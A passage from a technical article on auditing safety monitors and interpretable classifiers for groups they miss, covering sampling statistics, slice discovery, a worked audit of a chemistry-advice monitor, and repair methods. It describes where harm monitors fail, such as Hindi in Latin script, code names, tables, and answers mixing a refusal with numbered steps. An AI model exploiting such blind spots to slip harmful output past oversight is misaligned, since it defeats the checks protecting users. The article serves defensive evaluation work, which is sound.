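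In the first experiment, some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and the two versions' rounded prices matched for all but one apartment. The two-feature formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

Neither version considered the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. They therefore priced an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet at about $1.5 million. For comparison, a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet had sold for $649,000. The researchers measured how far participants moved away from the model's price for the invented apartment:

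| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimates before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | half warned about unusual apartments | smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

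People who saw the formula were therefore worse at correcting a large error, and the same result appeared in two further experiments with new participants. The harm was modest. The published test statistics imply that these people's corrections were about $37,000 smaller in the first experiment, and about $7,000 smaller when prices were a tenth as high. For the real two-bathroom apartment, showing the formula did not significantly change the size of corrections in the first three experiments.

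The two-feature formula helped people predict the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed that output no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. The warning in the fourth experiment removed most of the difference, which supports this explanation. They suggest flagging unusual cases automatically, asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until a user requests it. However, automatic flags would help a rare group only if the system could detect that its members were unusual.

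The participants were members of the public using a linear model, so trained reviewers of AI outputs might do better. The researchers used the formula to see that extra bathrooms would make the model's prices far too high, and they chose the test apartments accordingly. Readable models may therefore be most useful to people looking for cases the model will get wrong.

### A reading checklist

Someone reviewing a model for rare groups can work in this order:

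1. Before looking at any curve, ask experts to list the known risk factors, including those that affect few cases. Then check whether each one is in the model, dropped, or missing from the data. For a pneumonia model, this would show that nobody had recorded pregnancy.
2. Ask the developer for every feature offered to the model, its prevalence, and the stage at which any feature was lost. For a feature that a penalty removed, use the threshold formula given earlier to estimate the smallest effect the model would have kept. If the plausible effects are smaller than that, the feature's absence is no evidence that it doesn't matter.
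3. Count the cases and the positive outcomes behind each part of a curve. If a part rests on 20 answers and none of them was harmful, the true share of harmful answers could still be as high as 14%, using a 95% confidence limit.
4. Rank the terms by range as well as by average contribution, and read the curves of those that rise furthest. Check the number of cases again before treating a large effect as real.

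## Testing for missed groups

Reading a model's curves can suggest which groups it fails, but measuring how often it fails them requires labelled cases from those groups. A developer can first test the groups people can name, then compare the model with a more flexible one, and finally search the data for groups nobody has thought of.

### Groups that can be named

The list should cover who writes the text, what form it takes and what kind of harm it contains. For a chatbot monitor, this might mean languages and dialects, very long answers, conversations with many turns, and each category in the harm policy. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recommend adding text that mixes languages or scripts, and harmful messages that contain no harmful words, such as a stranger asking a child to keep their chats secret.

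The developer then measures recall and the false alarm rate for each group, at the threshold the monitor will use. Each rate needs an interval, because a small test can produce a perfect score by luck. If the true miss rate is m, a monitor catches all of n harmful cases with probability (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that the data still allow with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n:

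| Harmful cases tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When the monitor does miss some cases, Sabadin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". If k of n cases are missed and r = k/n, its limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

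with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Four misses in 20 give an interval from 8% to 42%, too wide to distinguish a good monitor from a poor one.

Comparing groups takes more data than checking one group against a limit. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, most groups had an error rate of 10% and one had a higher rate. An 80% chance of detecting the worse group required about 200 cases per group when its error rate was 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 when it was 5 points higher. These case counts apply to harmful and harmless cases separately.

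### Error rates by language and dialect

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. Their harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs or profanity. Their harmless ones resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting it in order to object. These are some of the results for a keyword list and two language models trained to detect unsafe content:

| Language | Keyword list: flagged / missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: flagged / missed | PolyGuard: flagged / missed |
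|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% / 60.7% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| Polish | 13.6% / 85.0% | 31.1% / 18.6% | 63.9% / 2.9% |
| Arabic | 4.3% / 100% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.0% / 100% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

"Flagged" is the false alarm rate, and "missed" is the miss rate. Judged by false alarms alone, all three systems appear to treat Hindi speakers best. The keyword list flagged no harmless Hindi because its Hindi words were in a different script from the text and matched none of it.

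The false alarm rates would be much lower on ordinary messages, since the researchers chose harmless cases that were easy to mistake for hate. The two language models were built to check requests to chatbots, a task that includes more than detecting hate speech. The researchers work for or advise a company that sells detection software, though they did not test its products.

Some of the differences in the table are no larger than chance would produce. If ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and the developer tests 100 cases in each, the worst language will look 9.2 points worse than the best on average. With 400 cases each, the average gap is still 4.6 points. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, don't solve this. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

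Sabadin and colleagues shuffle the results among languages many times and record how large a gap appears when language makes no difference. PolyGuard's false alarm rates differed by 12.3 points between Arabic and Hindi, but shuffling produced an average gap of 12.6 points, so this difference is not evidence of unequal treatment. Its miss rates differed by 39.3 points, compared with 12.7 expected by chance.

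The gaps that arise by chance are this large partly because the cases were not independent. Each language had about 140 harmful statements, but they came from only about 20 templates. A developer who produces ten versions of each test prompt has the same problem, and should keep all versions of a prompt together when shuffling.

Dialects need the same treatment, with labels from people who know them. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The human labels were part of the cause, since annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

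### When random sampling finds too few cases

If 0.1% of outputs are harmful and 1% of those belong to a certain group, only one output in 100,000 is a harmful case from the group. Finding 300 such cases by random sampling would take about 30 million labels. At ten seconds per label, that is about 83,000 hours of work.

Identifying the group before labelling reduces the number of labels needed the most. If the group is a language that makes up 1% of outputs, and software can identify it reliably, sampling only outputs in that language reduces the number of labels to about 300,000. This works only for groups that software can identify, and it introduces bias if the software misses some members. For example, a language detector that fails on Hindi in Latin script would exclude the cases on which the monitor may perform worst.

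Stratified sampling can reduce the number further. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) develops a version for social media companies, which EU law requires to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. The paper's keyword filter for toxic comments was nearly 95% accurate but had a recall of only 33%. To estimate recall, a company has to know how many harmful posts its filter missed, and these are scattered among the posts it left up.

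Stratified sampling sorts the unflagged outputs into bands by a second classifier's score, labels a random sample from each band, and averages the bands' harmful shares, weighted by band size. The most efficient plan allocates labels in proportion to w·√(h(1 − h)), where w is a band's share of outputs and h is its harmful share. Suppose 0.1% of a group's unflagged outputs are harmful, and 80% of these are in the top 2% by score. That top band would get 22% of the labels. To estimate the 0.1% share to within a fifth of its true value, a developer would need about 31,000 labels, compared with about 96,000 under simple random sampling.

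Nobody knows h in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each band. In their tests on 1.7 million news comments, stratification reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), drawing 60 cases from each of ten bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

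Importance sampling gives each case its own chance of selection, usually higher for cases that look risky. Each harmful case found then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes stratified sampling as less effective than importance sampling, while Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine the two in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. On the MNIST handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen by the combined method were about as useful as 900 random ones. With 50 labels on breast cancer data, ordinary importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling because its scores predicted the model's errors poorly, while the combined method did 1.65 times as well as random sampling.

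These estimates are unbiased (right on average over many repetitions), but a single estimate can still be badly wrong about a rare group. Suppose a monitor has cleared a million outputs, 1,000 of them harmful. Of the harmful outputs, 200 are among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold, and the other 800 are scattered among the remaining 980,000. The developer labels one in 20 of the outputs just below the threshold and one in 2,000 of the rest.

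The labeled sample contains about ten harmful outputs from the high scorers, which correctly represent 200, but an average of only 0.4 from the rest. Two times in three, the developer finds none among the rest and estimates 200 missed outputs, a fifth of the true number. Otherwise the estimate jumps to 2,200 or more. Reporting a separate upper limit for each band avoids this problem. If none of the 490 labeled outputs in the lower band is harmful, the upper limit on the harmful share is still 0.6%, or about 6,000 of 980,000 outputs.

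Importance sampling can also measure how often a chatbot produces rare harmful outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when asked once, but to 74% at least once when asked each 10,000 times. To avoid so many attempts, the researchers altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

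The method can underestimate a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces, and it counts only text that its judge labels as harmful. It can also supply test cases for a monitor. If the monitor is an activation probe, the developer must first run the harmful text through the original model, because the alteration changes the activations that the probe reads.

### Written and synthetic cases

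If real cases are too rare to find, people or language models can write them. This makes it easy to reach 300 cases, but the recall measured on them applies only to cases like the ones written. Sabadin and colleagues advise against relying on machine translation, since a translated test measures how a monitor handles translated text, which differs from what people write.

*HaloGuard 1.0* observes that prompts generated by language models are too grammatical and too explicit, and bases its own on real prompts to avoid this. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) warns that tests with generated text may measure signs of machine writing instead of the intended property. A monitor that had learned to flag machine-written text could score well on generated attacks and miss those written by people.

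How the prompts are written can also change the results. In *NodeSyn* (2026), one safety classifier flagged 0.07% of a chatbot's exchanges about self-harm when people wrote the questions. It flagged 0.19% with ordinary synthetic questions and 0.56% with questions designed to be more complex. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), the accuracy of OpenAI's moderation tool ranged from 18% to 99% across sets of harmful comments.

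*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures automatically by having a language model write new questions with checkable answers. These questions either explored new topics or varied questions that another model had got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B failed 86% of the questions developed from one general knowledge test. This rate reflects how well the search found failures, but is a poor guide to how often users would encounter them.

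A developer can check synthetic cases against real ones that the generator has never seen. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) tested this by hiding real minority cases, generating synthetic ones and comparing the two. The usual check compares synthetic cases with the generator's own training data. In 96% to 99% of the settings tested, that check underestimated how many synthetic cases resembled the majority. Even a few dozen real cases from the group are therefore more useful if the developer keeps them back for this comparison.

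Synthetic test sets can also be accurate overall but unreliable for small groups. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), a classifier's recall on synthetic images was within 1% of its recall on real ones, but the reliability of the results for each subgroup depended on the subgroup's size.

### Comparing the monitor with a flexible model

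A second, more flexible model can reveal groups that are missing from the list. One method is to train it to predict the first model's errors:

1. Take labelled cases that the monitor was not trained on, and split them in half.
2. For each case, subtract the monitor's probability from the true label (1 or 0). A large positive result means that the monitor underrated a harmful case.
3. Train the flexible model on one half to predict these errors. Give it every available feature, including those that the monitor dropped.
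4. On the other half, check whether the cases with the largest predicted errors really have large errors, and describe what they have in common.

*Multiaccuracy* (2018) turns this into a formal test. Let f(x) be the first model's prediction, y the true label, and h(x) the second model's prediction of the error f(x) − y, which has the opposite sign to the error in step 2. The first model passes if the average of h(x) × (f(x) − y) is no larger than a chosen tolerance. The researchers used ridge regression and decision trees as the second model, and found both effective at identifying groups on which the first model did badly.

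A test that averages over all cases can still miss a small group. In *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) therefore order the cases by predicted error. If the model fails a group, predicted and actual errors should agree at one end of this order but not elsewhere, so their test checks for a point where the relationship between them changes. The test more than doubled the chance of detecting a problem in a model that predicts deaths.

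The second model must also be able to represent what the first one missed. In the earlier role-play example, an additive model underrated severity by 0.49 when a request used role-play and was in a certain language, but its average error was exactly zero across all role-play requests and across all requests in that language. Ridge regression on the two separate features would therefore find nothing. A decision tree that picks one split at a time might stop before splitting on either feature, because neither split alone would reduce the error. A method that tests both features together, such as the pair search in EBMs, would find the group.

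Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the same way. If a monitor gives a 30% probability to equal numbers of prompts in two dialects, and the true shares are 50% in one and 10% in the other, its probability is right on average. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) explains that whether an audit detects such errors depends on the features it uses. A second model given only the monitor's score will find no error here, but one also given the dialect will.

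The other method is to run both models on unlabelled traffic and have people review the disagreements. This suits a developer with few labels, since reviewers read only the cases where at least one model must be wrong. They can also measure how often the models disagree in each language or format, which may point to a missed group before anyone has labelled a case.

Neither method finds a blind spot that both models share. Suppose a group has 100 harmful cases. The monitor catches 20, and the flexible model also misses 90% of the other 80, so it adds only eight. A developer who assumes that the two models together find every case will calculate the monitor's recall as 20/28, or 71%, when it is 20%. The comparison of AI judges showed that this much overlap in mistakes is realistic. A second model trained on different data is more likely to disagree with the monitor, but humans still need to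 review a random sample.

Comparing errors also fails if the labels are misleading, as in the asthma example, because the second model then has no errors to find.

### Searching for groups that nobody has named

Slice discovery, the automated search for subsets on which a model does unusually badly, can test thousands of possible groups. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, describe a system for data in tables. It tries combinations of up to four conditions, such as "female and married", and compares the model's AUC within each group with its overall AUC. Its score is

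size^α × balance^β × (overall AUC − group AUC)

where balance is the smaller class divided by the larger one, and α and β determine how much size and balance matter. To avoid listing the same problem repeatedly, the program subtracts the best score of any broader group. It also skips combinations that cannot beat the best ones found so far, which reduced one search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes.

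The program then tests each group on separate data. It draws 1,000 random sets of cases with the same size and class balance as the group, counts how many have an AUC at least as low as the group's, and corrects for the number of groups tested.

The researchers tested whether SubROC could find a rare group by planting one in the Adult data. They reversed the model's scores for 54 people, about 0.4% of those searched, which lowered the group's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. SubROC's top results closely matched the planted group. When they replaced AUC with either of two other measures of ranking, the top ten results barely overlapped with it.

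Reversing every score is an extreme failure, so this result provides little evidence about subtler ones. In the main tests on Adult, which gave full weight to size and balance, the five groups that SubROC ranked highest contained an average of 6,492 people, about half of those searched. Without these weights, the top five averaged 27 people, and none passed the significance test. Someone looking for small groups therefore has to reduce the weight on size and accept many more false leads.

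AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor scores every Thai prompt too low by the same amount, the AUC on Thai prompts does not change, but most of the harmful ones may fall below the threshold. A developer should therefore also search for groups with a high miss rate at the threshold in use.

*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues, 2026) presents LOCATOR, which computes an AUC for each person instead of dividing people into separate groups. Each AUC uses everyone's data but gives more weight to similar people. The weight is (1 − d)^15, where d is the average difference between two people across all features, on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.46, and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.04. An XGBoost model then learns which characteristics go with a low local AUC.

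The researchers applied LOCATOR to PREVENT, a model that American doctors use to predict heart disease. They divided the test patients into halves by predicted local AUC. PREVENT had an AUC of 0.78 in the worse half and 0.88 in the better one. Among 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, the same division gave 0.71 and 0.76. The second result is stronger evidence because the data were new and the sample was far larger. (The interval printed for the 0.78 runs from 0.69 to 0.77, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

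A group that includes half of all patients is not rare, and the weights make small groups hard to detect. Suppose 50 people differ from 5,000 others in only one of 20 yes/no features. Each of the others has a weight of 0.46, so the 5,000 make up 98% of the total weight in the local AUC of the 50.

A correctly specified model can also have a low local AUC. In one simulation, the researchers evaluated such a model, and LOCATOR still found one half with an AUC of 0.69 and another with 0.88. The worse half contained the people whose data were ambiguous, and no model with the same features could do better for them. The researchers suggest comparing the observed AUC with the AUC implied by the model's own probabilities. If the observed AUC is much lower, the model is wrong about the group. If the two are close, the model needs better features or the group is too uniform to rank.

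Text has no ready-made table of features, so people may have to say which errors belong together. In active slice discovery, a program selects cases one at a time, and a person says whether each belongs to a suspected group. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* on online comments labelled for toxicity, using activations from a Llama model. The program learned fastest when it selected the cases with the least certain predictions. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", 250 answers out of a possible 12,504 (2%) were enough to recognise members of the group with 85.8% accuracy. A simpler classifier with sparse autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000 answers (8%).

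Recognizing groups with typical words, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred answers. Recognition of some groups based on readers' reactions, such as "sad", barely improved with fewer than 1,000. All the groups came from existing labels, so the experiment shows how to find more members of a known group, not how to discover an unknown one. Accuracy is also a weak measure for rare groups.

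### False finds and decoys

Searching many groups turns up some that look bad by chance. Twenty yes/no features define 800 groups if each group uses one or two features. Suppose every group has 20 harmful cases and a true miss rate of 10%. About 35 groups will still show a miss rate of 25% or more, and the worst of them could be mistaken for a serious failure.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS, which uses artificial groups as decoys:

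1. Write down the yes/no properties to test before looking at any errors, and split the cases into a discovery set and a held-out set.
2. On the discovery set, calculate how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each property.
3. Create decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the cases. A decoy group has the same size as the real one, but any difference in its error rate is due to chance.
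4. Set the lowest cut-off at which chance would explain no more than 10% of the properties that pass.
5. On the held-out set, confirm a property only if the difference has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

For step 4, suppose there are 40 real properties and 200 decoys. If five decoys exceed a cut-off, about 40 × 5/200 = 1 real property should exceed it by chance. If ten real properties exceed it, an estimated 10% of them are false findings, and all ten go on to the held-out test.

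The researchers tried this on answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to three sets of questions. In one set they had deliberately made some questions harder by requiring more steps to look up the answer. The others came from public tests. They compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows:

| | Constructed questions | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
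|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Properties confirmed by JANUS | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a false report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Difference that JANUS detects 80% of the time | about 36 points | about 37 points | about 46 points |

JANUS found the planted difficulty with questions that had many steps, where the error rate was 65%, compared with 7.5% on the others. On LongBench v2, an ordinary slice search reported groups with error rates of up to 93%, while JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested. The two methods did not test exactly the same groups, so the difference in results doesn't prove that the 93% was due to chance.

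The chance of a false report is the probability that the method confirms at least one property when none has a real effect. On LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced this chance from 8.4% to 3.7%. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction had an even lower chance of a false report, and it confirmed the same six properties on the constructed questions. A developer with a fixed list of properties can therefore use that correction and keep the held-out check.

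Finding no bad group among so few cases is weak evidence that none exists. JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the simulated properties applied to half of all cases. Rarer groups are harder to detect, since a property that applied to 5% of an 80-case discovery set would have only four cases. A slice search is best used to suggest groups for which the developer then collects new cases.

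### A worked audit

Suppose a company wants to approve an additive monitor for dangerous chemistry advice, like the one in the introduction. Before testing, it sets limits of 20% on the miss rate and 3% on the false alarm rate for every group. A group passes if the intervals for both rates lie entirely below their limits, and fails if either interval lies entirely above its limit. Otherwise the company needs more data.

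The list has five groups. For ordinary English, Spanish and very long answers, the company finds cases by stratified sampling of real traffic. Native speakers write harmful answers in Hindi in Latin script, while the harmless ones are real. For answers that use code names for chemicals, past incidents supply only 40 harmful cases. The (invented) results, with 95% Wilson intervals, are:

| Group | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Result |
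|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 24 of 400 (4.1% to 8.8%) | 18 of 2,000 (0.6% to 1.4%) | pass |
| Spanish | 16 of 200 (5.0% to 12.6%) | 12 of 1,000 (0.7% to 2.1%) | pass |
| Hindi in Latin script | 62 of 200 (25.0% to 37.7%) | 4 of 1,000 (0.2% to 1.0%) | fail |
| Very long answers | 22 of 200 (7.4% to 16.1%) | 52 of 1,000 (4.0% to 6.8%) | fail |
| Code names | 6 of 40 (7.1% to 29.1%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.5% to 1.7%) | more data |

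With ten intervals, one could miss the true value by chance, so the company recalculates the intervals for the two failing groups at 99.5% confidence. The lower limits are 22.7% for misses in Hindi and 3.6% for false alarms on long answers, so both groups still fail. If the miss rate for code names stays at 15%, the company will need about 250 harmful cases to bring the upper limit below 20%.

Next, the company uses half of these cases to train a flexible model, which can combine features, to predict the monitor's errors. The model predicts the largest errors for answers that contain both a refusal and six or more numbered steps. In the other half of the cases, the monitor missed 12 of 15 harmful answers of this kind, or 80% (95% interval 55% to 93%). This is enough to show that the monitor fails on this group, although 15 cases would have been too few to show that it was safe even if it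 had caught them all.

The company sets aside the Hindi answers and the mixed refusals, and searches 600 other groups in the first half of the data. About 30 should look significant at the 5% level by chance, and 33 do. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, only one remains, answers laid out as tables. The monitor misses 7 of the 17 harmful tables, compared with about 6% of other harmful answers. In the second half it misses 3 of 16, still more than 10 percentage points worse than the rest. The company then collects 200 new harmful tables, and the monitor misses 18, or 9% (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 13.8%). Harmless tables also cause few false alarms, so the group passes. The miss rate fell from 41% to 19% to 9% across the three samples because the search had picked this group for its unusually bad result in the first.

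The company approves the monitor for ordinary answers in English and Spanish, including tables. It does not rely on the monitor for Hindi or for answers that combine a refusal with instructions, and sends it back for repair. Until it is repaired, people review any long answer the monitor flags before the system blocks that answer. The approval does not cover code names, or Tamil, for which the company had no reviewers.

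## Correcting a model that misses a group

The company in the audit has to repair a monitor that misses harmful answers in Hindi and answers that combine a refusal with instructions. A large neural network in its place would be unreadable and may be unnecessary. Some remedies change only how the model learns its curves. Others add terms, split the model by group or put a second model on top of the first, all of which give reviewers more to read. It makes sense to try them roughly in that order.

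### Training settings and penalties

In an EBM, the simplest change is to switch from greedy to cyclic training by setting `greedy_ratio` to 0 and turning `cyclic_progress` on. The direct evidence that this helps small groups is limited because it comes from groups of a few dozen or a few hundred people. Cyclic training can also fit noise in rare features, so reviewers need to check how many cases each step in a curve is based on.

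Other settings in InterpretML help with particular kinds of group. If a language has only seven cases, lowering `min_cat_samples` from 10 to 5 stops the program from merging it with other rare languages. If a group falls within a narrow range of a numerical feature, the developer can set the cut points by hand to give the group its own bin. The `bags` option assigns cases to training or to the early-stopping check, so the developer can make sure that both include members of the group.

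If a method applies an explicit penalty for each feature, the developer can lower it for features that experts consider important. The rare feature in the earlier example, with a prevalence of 0.5% and an effect of 0.6 among 10,000 cases, reduced the summed squared error by 17.9, so a penalty of 20 kept it out of the model. Lowering its penalty to 17 would be enough on average to include it. But the reduction in error varies between samples, and with outcome noise of standard deviation 0.5, the penalty has to fall to about 11.6 for the model to include the feature in 95% of samples.

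At a penalty of 11.6, a useless feature has almost no chance of getting in, because random noise would give it a gain of only 0.25 on average. At a penalty of 1, about 5% of useless features would get in. A developer who lowered the penalty to 1 for 1,000 rare words could expect about 45 false effects.

McTavish and colleagues name the uniform penalty as a limitation of their own method, M-GAM, which handles missing values. M-GAM adds two kinds of term to the usual curves. One changes the score by a fixed amount when a value is missing, and the other adjusts one feature's curve when a different feature is missing:

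score = f0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ bj·[xj missing] + Σ ajkt·[xj missing and xk ≤ t]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing oxygen values with the average. If the developer marked those values as missing again, M-GAM could give the unmeasured patients their own term, and the curve for everyone else would not need a sudden drop at 332.

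With 49 features and ten steps per curve, there are 490 ordinary steps and 23,520 possible adjustments. M-GAM penalizes adjusting a curve already in the model as much as adding a new feature. McTavish and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty for adjustments but leave this to future work. They also warn that patterns of missing data can change after deployment. If a hospital starts testing healthier patients, for example, a missing result no longer means what it did in training, so reviewers need to know why values are missing.

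### Weighting the group

Another way to keep a rare feature is to make errors on the group count more. Training then minimises

Σ wi × lossi + L × (number of features)

where wi is the weight of case i. Suppose the 50 people with the rare feature each get a weight of w and everyone else keeps a weight of 1. Including the feature now lowers the weighted squared error by

50w × 9,950 / (50w + 9,950) × d²

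With an effect d of 0.6, this passes the penalty of 20 when w reaches 1.12. Because of chance variation, that weight gives the feature only an even chance of staying in. The table shows what larger weights achieve and what they cost, again with outcome noise of 0.5:

| Weight w | Chance of keeping the feature if its effect is 0.6 | Chance of keeping it if it has no effect | Typical error in a common feature's effect |
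|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | under 0.1% | 0.010 |
| 1.12 | 50% | under 0.1% | 0.010 |
| 1.73 | 95% | under 0.1% | 0.010 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 4% | 0.016 |
| 199 | over 99.9% | 37% | 0.071 |

A weight of 1.73 therefore adds almost no noise. A weight of 199 makes the 50 people count as much as the other 9,950 combined, but it reduces the effective sample size for everything the groups share from 10,000 to 199. The common feature in the earlier example had an effect of 0.1, so an error of 0.071 would make its curve close to useless. A lower penalty for the rare feature would keep that feature in the model without adding noise to the other curves.

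Even a small weight on the rare feature can cause false alarms within the group. Suppose the scores of harmless cases have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the threshold flags 1% of them. If keeping the rare feature adds 0.6 to every member's score, the false alarm rate among harmless members rises to about 13%. Reviewers should therefore measure both the false alarm rate and the miss rate for the group after any reweighting.

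Weighting works poorly when no feature identifies the group, because the model can then only raise its baseline for everyone. Giving each of the 50 members a weight of 199 raises the baseline by 0.3. This reduces the error for the members from 0.6 to 0.3, but the model now overrates the other 9,950 people by 0.3. If the threshold stays the same, the false alarm rate for everyone rises from 1% to about 4%.

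Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, chooses the weights automatically. It looks for the model f whose worst group does as well as possible:

minimise over f: max over groups g of (1/ng) × Σ loss(f(xi), yi), summed over the ng members of g

The usual algorithm gives each group a weight. After every training step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to 27% and 73%.

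Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, and it adds weight to any group with high loss, whether the model neglects that group or the group's labels are noisy. If raters often disagree about a certain dialect, the loss on that dialect stays high whatever the model predicts, and the algorithm keeps adding weight to it. Group DRO also can't supply a missing feature. In the example above, it would raise everyone's baseline by 0.3, just as the weight of 199 did.

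### Adding cases from the group

Collecting more data from the group avoids most of these drawbacks. In the running example, six more people with the rare feature would raise the feature's expected gain to the level of the penalty, and about 30 more would give it a 95% chance of staying in the model. Unlike weights, new cases also make the estimate for the group more precise.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) compared new data with reweighting for a filter that screens prompts to image generators. The filter is a small language model, so it isn't interpretable the way a GAM is. They took 4,616 prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Jamaican English. They then trained the filter on equal-sized sets of about 4,150 prompts, with different shares of standard English.

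They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. Balanced sampling fills each training batch with equal numbers, on average, from 12 groups, one for each combination of language variety and label. Their version of group DRO uses the same batches but minimises the worst group's loss. The results are averages over ten training runs:

| Standard English in training data | Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in false alarm rate |
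|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ordinary | 95.04% | 68.17% | 11.47 points |
| 99.5% | ordinary | 97.72% | 84.58% | 5.24 points |
| 99.5% | balanced sampling | 98.70% | 90.79% | 3.00 points |
| 99.5% | group DRO | 98.73% | 91.50% | 2.93 points |
| 99% | ordinary | 99.95% | 99.54% | 0.12 points |
| 17% (all varieties equal) | ordinary | 100.00% | 99.95% | 0.00 points |

The training set contained about 21 dialect prompts at 99.5% standard English and about 42 at 99%. Adding about 21 prompts helped far more than either change to the training method. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of group DRO to its balanced batches, because the worst-group loss added only 0.7 points. But worst-group accuracy at that mixture had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points between runs, so even the gain from balanced sampling could be due to chance.

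The task was also unusually easy. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky requests and the harmless ones from captions of ordinary photographs, which probably explains why accuracies were close to 100%. A harder task may need many more than 42 examples. The dialect text was machine-written, and nearly all the extra errors on it were false alarms, so the study provides little evidence about how to correct a classifier that misses harmful prompts.

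In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) provide better evidence on missed harm. They retrained Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, on prompts from Taiwan. Most came from real users, but another language model wrote about half of the unsafe ones as variants of safe prompts. Recall on a Taiwanese test set rose from 56.4% to 94.0%. The original model had often missed sexual slang from Taiwanese Hokkien and hostile remarks phrased as casual gossip questions, a common format on Taiwanese forums.

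The researchers also tested whether the share of unsafe prompts in the training data mattered:

| Training data | Prompts | Unsafe | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 16,267 | 7.18% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 0.2% |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 50% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.9% |

The natural mixture gave higher precision and slightly lower recall than the balanced version. But on a test set of about 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts, the balanced version caught only about three more unsafe prompts and raised only about four more false alarms. Its training set was also a seventh the size of the natural one, which could account for either difference.

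These results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues, who balanced language varieties as well as labels. Chu and colleagues balanced only safe and unsafe prompts, all from the same community. A developer can therefore add more cases from a neglected group while keeping its natural share of harmful ones. The new data should include harmless cases too, or the model may learn to treat the group itself as a sign of harm, as an early version of HaloGuard did with non-Latin scripts.

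Training a GAM on new cases helps only if its features capture what is different about those cases. If the chemistry monitor counts hazardous substances by looking them up in an English list, the count will still miss Hindi names, no matter how many Hindi answers are added to the training data.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

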